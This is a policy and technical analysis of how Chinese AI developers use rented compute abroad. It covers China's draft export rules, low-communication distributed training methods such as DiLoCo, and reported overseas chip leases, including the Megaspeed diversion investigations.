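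The draft's restrictions also depend on a model's training data. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订* ("Revising the technology export catalogue"), explains that models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class, would be banned from export, and those trained on "important data" would need a licence. This licence requirement would not apply if no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data were important data and the model met several safeguards, or if the important data were lawfully public. A developer therefore could not avoid these rules by training on sensitive data in China and sending only the finished model's weights abroad.

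It is unclear how China's proposed export controls on AI technology would apply to a developer that uploads its own unpublished model to a rented server. Under the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, which the technology site IT之家 (2026) reprinted in *商务部回应* ("The Commerce Ministry responds"), the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or a programming interface would not. Automatic licences would be available for models on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* lists computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas, and joint research using foreign resources, among the other cases that would qualify for these licences. But Chinese developers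 training abroad typically lease data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate, and it is not obvious that these would qualify.

Training a model from scratch abroad might raise fewer problems, because its weights would be created outside China. But the unpublished code and architecture would still have to leave the country, even for a small experiment that tests part of a restricted model's design.

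Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures* (2026) noted on 20 November that China had not yet settled which technologies and activities the rules will cover. Since 16 October, an interim rule has required companies to register such exports, including transfers that were already under way. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether the system will be little more than paperwork or will give Beijing a new way to control its open-source developers. If approval is automatic, the effect on work abroad should be small.

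### Secrets on rented machines

A data-centre operator physically controls the machines, and a dishonest employee might copy what is on them. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a single large drive or a few smaller ones. Encryption protects files in storage and on the way to the data centre, but the files normally have to be unencrypted while the chips process them. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential-computing mode that shields data in use from the operator, but the customer has to trust Nvidia's design and set the system up correctly.

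The harm from a theft depends on the developer's business. For a company that sells access to a secret model, the weights are among its most valuable assets. A company that intends to publish its weights loses less if they leak a few weeks early, but it may care a great deal about its training code, cleaned data and experimental results. It can keep the most sensitive experiments at home and send routine ones abroad, though this gives up some of the advantage of renting.

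### Nine kinds of work compared

The table applies the five questions to a developer in China with a one-trillion-parameter model. "Restricted" refers to models above the thresholds in the draft catalogue. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples.

| Work | Exchange with work at home | Data to move | What a thief could gain | Moving between Nvidia and Huawei chips | Chinese legal limits | Can it move abroad? |
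|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Results only | Often under 100 gigabytes | New ideas and code | Speed results may not carry over | Few, unless they use a restricted model's design | Easily |
| Scaling-law runs | Results only | Up to several TB | The formula behind the next final run | Formula carries over, chip speed does not | As for small experiments | Easily |
| Synthetic data | Finished text comes back | 2 TB of weights out, text back | Little if the model is public | Needs only inference code | Few for a public model | Easily |
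| Evaluation | New weights for each version | 2 TB per version | Unreleased weights, test questions | Needs only inference code | Licence for restricted weights | Yes |
| Rollouts, with the trainer at home | New weights every few updates | 2 TB each time | Unreleased weights | Rounding differences can disturb training | Licence for restricted weights | With difficulty |
| Fine-tuning | Finished weights come back | 2 TB each way, plus examples | Clients' records | Training code must run on both | Strict for personal and important data | Depends on the data |
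| Whole pretraining run | Finished weights come back | Tens of TB out, 2 TB back | Data, code and weights | Custom kernels need rewriting | Data rules, licence for restricted code | Yes, to a large cluster |
| Inference for users in China | Constant, but small | 2 TB once, then requests | Users' conversations | Commonly runs on Chinese chips | Strict for personal data | Poor fit |
| Inference for foreign users | Little | 2 TB per version | The weights | Needs only inference code | Licence for restricted weights | Yes |

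Small experiments are the easiest to move. A model with one billion parameters needs about 20 billion training tokens by the usual rule, or 80 gigabytes of text, which takes about a minute to send. Generating synthetic data is almost as easy to move, because a developer can run a published model abroad and bring back only the text. A trillion tokens would take up 4 terabytes and could be sent home in less than an hour.

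Moving a whole pretraining run abroad is easier than moving reinforcement learning rollouts without their trainer. Pretraining chips exchange far more data, but that data stays inside one building. The constraint is finding thousands of suitable chips on one fast network, with enough power to run them for months. A developer that can rent many small clusters abroad but no large one should move its experiments and keep the large run at home.

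Personal information is a greater obstacle than distance to serving users in China from abroad. Users' conversations and account details can contain it, and a popular service would soon pass the threshold of a million people. Distance adds only a small delay. Beijing is roughly 4,400 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request and its answer take at least 44 milliseconds to travel. Real routes are slower, but a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer anyway. The developer also has less reason to send this work abroad because Chinese chips already do much of it.

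Chinese companies already use Southeast Asian data centres to serve overseas customers, the Irish Times reports. Under the draft catalogue, they would need an export licence, perhaps an automatic one, to install a restricted model's weights in Singapore. They would not need one to serve the same model from China, even if customers noticed no difference.

### When access ends

Engineers can run most foreign jobs remotely from China, so developers don't necessarily have to move staff abroad. But someone still has to prepare the data, deal with the provider and set up a local company if one is needed. A developer that mixes Nvidia and Huawei chips also needs people who know both systems. This overhead is the greatest burden for a small company with a single large run, because a company that rents abroad for years can spread it over many jobs.

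The provider, its government or the United States may also end the rental. A week after the Wall Street Journal's article, Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) reported that the Malaysian government was looking into whether Chinese companies were using Malaysia to evade US export controls. In November 2026 the new US restrictions made the risk much more immediate. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would leave everyone in China with less advanced compute and would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba warned that they might affect some of its plans for data centres abroad.

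Suddenly losing cloud access does the least damage when jobs are short. A developer might lose a few days of experiments but keep the results of earlier ones. In a long pretraining run, it could lose months of work unless it had copied a checkpoint home. Those copies are easy to make, since sending the 14 TB checkpoint once a day would occupy a 10-gigabit line for about three hours. Resuming the run in China is harder, because the developer needs enough free chips there and, if they are Huawei's, training code that already runs on them.

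## Splitting a single training run between distant sites

A developer with chips in China and Malaysia can give each site its own job, such as a final run at one and experiments at the other. The sites then only need to swap files before and after each job. The developer can also train one model at both sites at the same time, which is much harder but would allow a run too large for either site alone.

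*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link their own clusters from communities that pool computers over the internet. A Chinese developer renting abroad would have a few large sites, like a cloud company, but might have to connect them over ordinary internet lines, as the communities do.

### Why the sites have to exchange data

Standard training already uses several identical copies of the model, so the simplest way to spread a run over several sites is to give each site a copy, an arrangement known as data parallelism. At every step, each site calculates a gradient from its share of a batch of text. The gradient has one number per parameter, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same average to every copy.

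If two sites each process half of the batch, the average of their gradients is the gradient of the whole batch, so the model learns the same thing it would have learned at a single site, apart from rounding. Without exchanging gradients, each copy would learn from only half of the text, and the developer would end up with two weaker models. Averaging their parameters at the end works poorly, because copies that train separately for a long time tend to converge to different solutions.

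A gradient has as many numbers as the model. For 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, two sites must each send 200 GB per exchange. Over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second in each direction, this takes:

(200 × 8) ÷ 100 = 16 seconds

If the chips spend five seconds processing text and then wait 16 seconds for the exchange, they are busy less than a quarter of the time. Engineers can start sending parts of the gradient while the chips calculate the rest, but the chips would still have to wait because sending takes much longer than the calculation. Exchanging once every 100 steps would cut the average exchange time to 0.16 seconds a step, or about 3 per cent of the total. The distance between the sites adds only a few hundredths of a second.

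Adding sites increases the amount of data each one has to send. When *n* sites pass data around a ring, each sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the gradient, which is 1 times for two sites and 1.75 times for eight.

### Building a faster line

A company with enough money can keep ordinary data parallelism and build a network that can support it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters using about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

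Epoch AI first estimates how much time the sites have for each exchange. Very large batches bring little extra benefit per token, so it assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, or about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take no more than 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the exchange, so the run would take at most five days longer even if the exchange never overlapped with computation. Signals need 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 kilometres of fibre, which leaves enough time to send the data if each link carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second.

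The network would cost about $410 million, according to Epoch AI, which is little compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. However, the company would need permits to lay fibre across many states. Google has used this approach to split a training run for Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested it with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

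A tenant with one site in China and another in Malaysia is in a much weaker position. To exchange the gradient of a one-trillion-parameter model in a quarter of a second, it would need:

(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 0.25 = 64 terabits a second

That is about a third of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that Epoch AI uses for comparison. A company renting a few thousand chips is unlikely to obtain that much capacity across several borders, so it would have to reduce the amount of data the sites exchange.

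### DiLoCo

The best-known method for this is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every site starts from the same parameters and trains alone for *H* ordinary steps, called inner steps. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved and make one joint outer update. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θₘ is the copy at site *m* after its inner steps, the average change over *M* sites is:

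Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which is the same as averaging the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds. Every site then receives the new shared model and starts another round. Sending Δ takes as much data as sending a gradient, so the saving in traffic comes from sending it only once every *H* steps.

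In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged data every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same number of steps and the same compute. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. However, a single worker that used the same compute over eight times as many steps reached 14.72. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent.

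These models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested whether the method still works as models grow. They tuned DiLoCo and data parallelism separately at each size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and set *H* to 30. The table shows how loss, a measure of prediction error, changed compared with ordinary data parallelism.

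| Model size (parameters) | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and at 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two copies of the model does slightly better than ordinary data-parallel training. Charles and colleagues report that DiLoCo also beat data-parallel training at 4 and 10 billion parameters, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

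The single-copy column shows that DiLoCo beats ordinary training even when there is nothing to exchange between sites, because the outer momentum helps by itself. A developer with one large site could therefore use DiLoCo too. Compared with single-copy DiLoCo, splitting the 2.4-billion-parameter run raises the loss by about 0.3 per cent for two copies and 1.5 per cent for eight.

Making up for a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from the same study that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If the compute needed rises by the same factor each time the number of copies doubles, two copies need about 14 per cent more than one. That is a rough figure from small models, and it may be lower for large ones, given the trend in the table.

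### What later versions changed

In the original method, chips sit idle while the whole model crosses the network at the end of each round. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep training. It also shrinks each transmitted number to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates a combined bandwidth reduction of about 100 times compared with plain data parallelism.

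Compression has a sharp limit. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09 per cent, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent and made the model useless.

They also found that extra copies hurt in part because the changes different sites propose are almost at right angles to each other, so they partly cancel out when averaged. If each change has length *R*, the average of *M* changes has a length of about *R*/√*M*, or only 0.35*R* for eight sites. The researchers therefore average the lengths and directions separately and recombine them. With 16 copies, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5. The problem is not fully solved, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still treats poorer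 merging as a tradeoff for DiLoCo's reduced communication.

The main change in Decoupled DiLoCo is that sites no longer wait for each other. At each step, a central program on ordinary processors collects one of 24 fragments, merges the versions that have arrived, and sends the result back. It can proceed with a single site's version but waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since the last exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) instead drops the requirement that all sites agree exactly after each round, which should help large networks more than a pair of sites.

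In simulations of training a 5-billion-parameter model across two data centres, with one second of computing per step, data parallelism needed 113 gigabits a second of bandwidth to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 1.9 gigabits a second, or 0.49 with 4-bit compression. Longer steps reduce the requirement further because they allow more time to send each fragment.

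Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The groups were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes as relatively achievable over existing lines between data centres. The run went about as fast as one with all the chips in a single data centre, while data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The paper calls the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve much more bandwidth.

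Google's researchers tested quality on smaller models. At 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight copies averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 67.8 and 56.2 for data parallelism. After further training on instructions and worked examples, a 5-billion-parameter DiLoCo model did better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but worse on a test of broad knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). The researchers contrast their results with *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), in which another variant of DiLoCo did worse than data parallelism even in pretraining. Good results may therefore depend on careful tuning.

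### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to split because a single site can do all the updating, sending weights to the other sites and getting rollouts back. Those sites can use slightly old weights, since an older version of the model can still produce a correct solution worth learning from.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind by Prime Intellect, a company that builds systems for decentralised training. The company further trained QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. All the updates took place on one trusted cluster, and volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on machines ranging from consumer graphics cards to full H100 servers.

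In each round, the cluster sent 62 GB of weights through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. The volunteers' machines produced 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems. Since a volunteer could cheat by running a smaller model, other computers checked samples of the work before the cluster used it. In the run with shorter answers, enough checked attempts were ready about 22 minutes after the weights had gone out. The cluster took about as long to train on the previous set, so it spent little time waiting.

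The rollouts came from weights that were at least two rounds old. In earlier trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did not slow learning. Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training on them, partly because the system discarded any problem on which all 16 attempts received the same score. Most of the computing therefore ran on machines with no fast connection to each other.

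The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. The run is stronger evidence that the logistics are workable than that the method can produce a leading model.

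The same approach should work for larger models if the connection is faster. Sending the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model at 10 gigabits a second takes 27 minutes, about twice as long as INTELLECT-2's transfers. If each round also took 20 to 30 minutes, the delay would be close to the one in INTELLECT-2's training. INTELLECT-2's cluster made eight updates per round before sending new weights, so a foreign site that is five updates behind may be acceptable.

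### The gap to frontier runs

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest pretraining runs over the internet by the end of 2025 had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even the top of that range was about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, a frontier model.

One of these runs was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Each machine trained alone for about 38 minutes, or 100 inner steps, and then the machines spent 7 minutes exchanging their changes to the model at 8 bits per number. Nous Research, the company behind Consilience 40B, also developed DeMo, a method that sends the largest changes first and saves small ones until they add up to something large enough to send. Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model by placing different layers on different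 machines, so that no machine had to hold the whole model. Those machines exchange intermediate results instead of gradients, and Pluralis compressed those results by up to 100 times.

Epoch AI calculates that without such methods, training a model like DeepSeek V3 with plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. It considers much larger runs technically feasible if developers combine the methods, though they have not tested many of the combinations at scale.

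Epoch AI sees the supply of chips as the bigger obstacle. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, roughly a 300th of the rate a frontier data centre could reach. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips this decade.

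This obstacle matters less to a company that can pay for thousands of chips at each of two sites. It needs only two copies of the model, does not have to check the work of strangers, and can reserve a network line between the sites. But most such companies choose a single site if they can. Epoch AI expects developers to build large campuses first and link distant ones only when they cannot get enough power in one place. Even Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in one location.

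### Sites in two countries with different chips

For a developer with Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Huawei chips in China, bandwidth looks manageable. Suppose the two sites train a one-trillion-parameter model with five-second steps, exchange every parameter once in 24 steps, and use 4 bits per number. Each site would then have to send:

(10¹² × 4) ÷ (24 × 5) ≈ 33 gigabits a second

With 100 inner steps, as in INTELLECT-1, the required bandwidth falls to 8 gigabits a second. A large company could plausibly reserve a line that fast, though the resulting model might be somewhat worse.

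Whether splitting a run is worthwhile depends on the relative size of the sites. If splitting requires 14 per cent more compute, as in the rough estimate based on Epoch AI's figures, two equally fast sites would finish about 1.75 times as quickly as one. Adding a foreign site with a fifth of the home site's speed would make the run only about 5 per cent faster, and adding one with a tenth would slow it down. The developer would do better to use such a small site for experiments.

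It is less certain that a single run can use different types of chip. Douillard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that all the chips at one site must be alike but that different sites could use different types. Google has since tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper names one generation as v5p but gives the other as v5e in one place and v6e in another. The slowest group of chips was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added random speed differences of another 10 per cent.

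When every group waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. Letting the central program proceed as soon as any one group was ready raised this to 100 per cent but cut the average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the brief wait for other groups brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving the chips idle. Differences in speed between groups therefore seem manageable, at least for a small model trained on 26 billion tokens.

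Google's test used two kinds of TPU, but not chips from two makers with separate software. In principle DiLoCo suits such a mixture, because the sites exchange only changes to the parameters. The Malaysian site could train with 8-bit numbers and the Chinese site with 16-bit ones, as long as they convert the changes to a common format. But the developer would still need training code for both kinds of chip, and a faulty kernel at one site would introduce errors into the shared model. Google's result is therefore weak evidence that a frontier run on Nvidia and Huawei chips would work. Google has also compared the quality of DiLoCo-trained models only up to 10 billion parameters.

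Reinforcement learning suits this pair of sites better. The developer could run the trainer on Nvidia chips and generate rollouts on Huawei chips, which would need only inference code. INTELLECT-2 also had a partial remedy for rounding differences. Its trainer recalculated every token's probability because the inference software's figures had proved unreliable. Recalculating takes extra computation, and the Huawei chips would still generate the text with slightly different arithmetic from the trainer's.

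Chinese law could interfere with either arrangement. DiLoCo lets each site train on its own data, and Douillard and colleagues found that dividing the text by subject did little harm to the final model. The developer could therefore keep sensitive records in China and train on public text in Malaysia. But parameters trained on those records would cross the border in every round, and exporting them could require a licence under the draft export catalogue if the model were a leading one.

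A split run would, however, give some protection against a sudden loss of access. Both sites hold a complete and recent copy of the model, and Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training when a site drops out. If the foreign provider cut off the developer, the home site could carry on, though the run would take longer on the remaining chips.

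## How Chinese developers have used rented compute abroad

Chinese developers that rent compute abroad seem to have avoided the difficulties of splitting a training run by moving whole jobs. News organisations have reported several large deals since 2025, sometimes including the number of chips and their intended use. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources and trade records, because the companies seldom discuss whom they rent compute to or from.

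### How the leases are arranged

Many of the cloud companies in Southeast Asia are neoclouds, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. A neocloud may buy its servers from one company and house them in another's data centre.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also tried to buy chips for their own data centres abroad, which required an American licence. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, they applied to buy 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action.

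ByteDance planned to lease computing power in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, a Singapore neocloud. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Aolani would install 36,000 B200s there for ByteDance's AI research and development. The B200 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's, and does the work of about 2.5 H100s. Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. w.media also gives a figure of 500 "GPUs", which probably refers to racks, since 500 racks of 72 chips make 36,000.

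Aolani then operated hardware worth about $100 million, so the order was 25 times as large as its existing business. A company of that size has to borrow to fill such an order, and its lenders depend on the tenant continuing to pay. Bankers began to reassess the financing after the United States announced its new rule in November 2026, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The order for 36,000 chips is therefore better evidence of ByteDance's demand than of its actual use.

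Large American cloud companies also lease directly to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, the company behind WeChat, for five years, but cancelled the deal in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concerns.

### Flagship models trained in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training the latest versions of their large language models, Qwen and Doubao, in Southeast Asian data centres. They said offshore training had increased steadily since April, when the US government moved to restrict sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Neither company responded to the newspaper's questions. The report, as republished in the Irish Times, does not include the number of chips, the sites or the model versions.

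The Wall Street Journal supported the account a year later, reporting that China's top AI developers still relied on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stage of training, and that many had used data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Alibaba and Moonshot AI depend more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware.

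ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese developers carry signs of training on Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, the developers must have rented or smuggled the chips, because Chinese companies cannot legally buy them for use in China. The signs do not show where the chips were.

ByteDance's largest foreign site is probably in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. DayOne, which runs the two largest of the Johor data centres that probably have Chinese tenants, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this customer to be ByteDance. But ByteDance also needs computing power to recommend videos, so the revenue is weak evidence of how much of Johor's capacity trains AI models.

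### INF Tech in Indonesia and Tencent in Japan

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tan summarises. The company trained AI systems for finance and science on them. Tan does not say who owns the chips or whether INF Tech was training finished products, running trials or adapting existing models.

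Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. That is $80,000 per chip, more than the roughly $69,000 per chip that Aolani's servers would have cost to buy. The price would be about $3 per chip-hour over a three-year contract, or about $1.80 over five years. Tan does not report what Tencent ran on the chips. The Tencent president's warning about training timelines concerned all of the company's advanced compute, not just the Japanese chips.

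### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), citing business filings, reports that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue grew from zero to $294 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $294 million would rent about 17,000 H100s for a year.

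Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought nearly $2 billion worth of advanced Nvidia products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. In *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, the New York Times traced the purchases through trade records and found that Megaspeed had sent the chips to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Alibaba seems to have been the most important of these customers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel call it the primary one in *MegaSpeed*, though they could not get access to test Megaspeed's service. It is not clear from the published accounts whether Alibaba used the chips for experiments, final training or inference.

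US authorities suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, which would be smuggling and was illegal even while remote access was legal. They suspect this partly because Megaspeed imported more hardware than observers could find in use. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. The site is a weak source, but it cites a named trade-data company.

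136,000 chips would draw about 95 megawatts at the H100's 700 watts each, before counting cooling or the higher draw of Blackwells. Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, and Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, had set aside another 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed in Malaysia, for a total of 86.4 megawatts. The gap does not show that chips went missing, because Megaspeed also used sites in Indonesia and some hardware may have been waiting for installation.

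People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of chips to go to China. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Free Malaysia Today, that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The chips' presence there does not by itself show that Megaspeed supplied them.

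Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said several inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry has since disputed this, saying Speedmatrix "has never been cleared". Thairath Online reported in April 2026 that Nvidia had repeatedly said it had found no evidence of diversion, although Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025.

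Three countries are investigating:

- In the United States, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal one, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.
- Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that went through the city to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.
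- Malaysia had no investigation on 10 November 2026 but announced one three days later. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that customs officers and the trade ministry are trying to establish whether anyone re-exported the chips unlawfully.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence to receive goods under US export controls. The department will reject licence applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes from the text of the rule that the department based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that diversion had occurred. The list includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called this a mistake and said that Apex had never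 redirected restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

Megaspeed has been losing its landlords. Bridge gave the 68.4 megawatts to another cloud provider, Zenlayer, and informed its lenders in February 2026. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending the Speedmatrix contract.

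### DeepSeek's training at home

DeepSeek remains the main reported exception to offshore training. It first relied on its stock of Nvidia chips in China, but the Wall Street Journal's sources say it has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has not yet released the model. If the run succeeds mainly on that hardware, it will show that Chinese chips can support large-scale frontier training.

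DeepSeek, which trains its models at home, has still faced shortages of computing power. In mid-November 2026 it limited the length of documents its chatbot would read because it was moving computing power to training, according to people familiar with the matter. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said a lack of computing capacity had contributed to repeated slowdowns in research over the past year. DeepSeek's example shows that a developer can build strong models without renting compute abroad, but such a developer might still benefit from renting it.

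### What the foreign chips were for

If Chinese developers sent only non-core work abroad, losing access to rented compute there would not interrupt their final training runs at home. The table compares the work reported for each user.

| User | Chips and place | Experiments | Final training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Number not reported, Southeast Asia | Not reported | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Yes, for overseas customers |
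| ByteDance | Number not reported, Southeast Asia | Not reported | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Yes, for overseas customers |
| ByteDance, through Aolani | 36,000 B200s planned, Malaysia | Planned, as part of research and development | Not specified | Not reported |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwells, Indonesia | Possible | Possible, for specialised models | Not reported |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s, Japan | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
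| Alibaba, through Megaspeed | Number rented not reported, Southeast Asia | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| DeepSeek | Own Nvidia chips and Huawei chips, China | At home, as far as reported | At home | Not reported |

Reports of training Alibaba's and ByteDance's "latest" models, and of early-stage training of "flagship" models, most naturally refer to pretraining for release, though journalists often use "training" loosely and the word can also cover trials and fine-tuning. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects limits on remote access to hit the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Alibaba and ByteDance, the two companies with the most direct reporting, therefore probably send some core work abroad.

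Experiments may still have used more of the rented chip-hours than final training runs did. Final runs made up only about 10 to 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. A company that leases a cluster for five years and trains a flagship model on it for three months also has plenty of time left for other work. None of the reports shows how a developer divided its rented compute between experiments and final runs, so this is an inference from how other companies spend their compute.

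### Estimates of total rented compute

Estimates of China's total rented compute use H100 equivalents, which rate each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100.

| Estimate | Rented compute, in H100 equivalents | Share of all compute available to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | About 36% |
| King, May 2026 | Between 0.67 and 9 million, probably near the low end | Not given as a share |
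| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 20%, or a third of compute suitable for frontier training |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Not reported | About a third by the end of 2027 |

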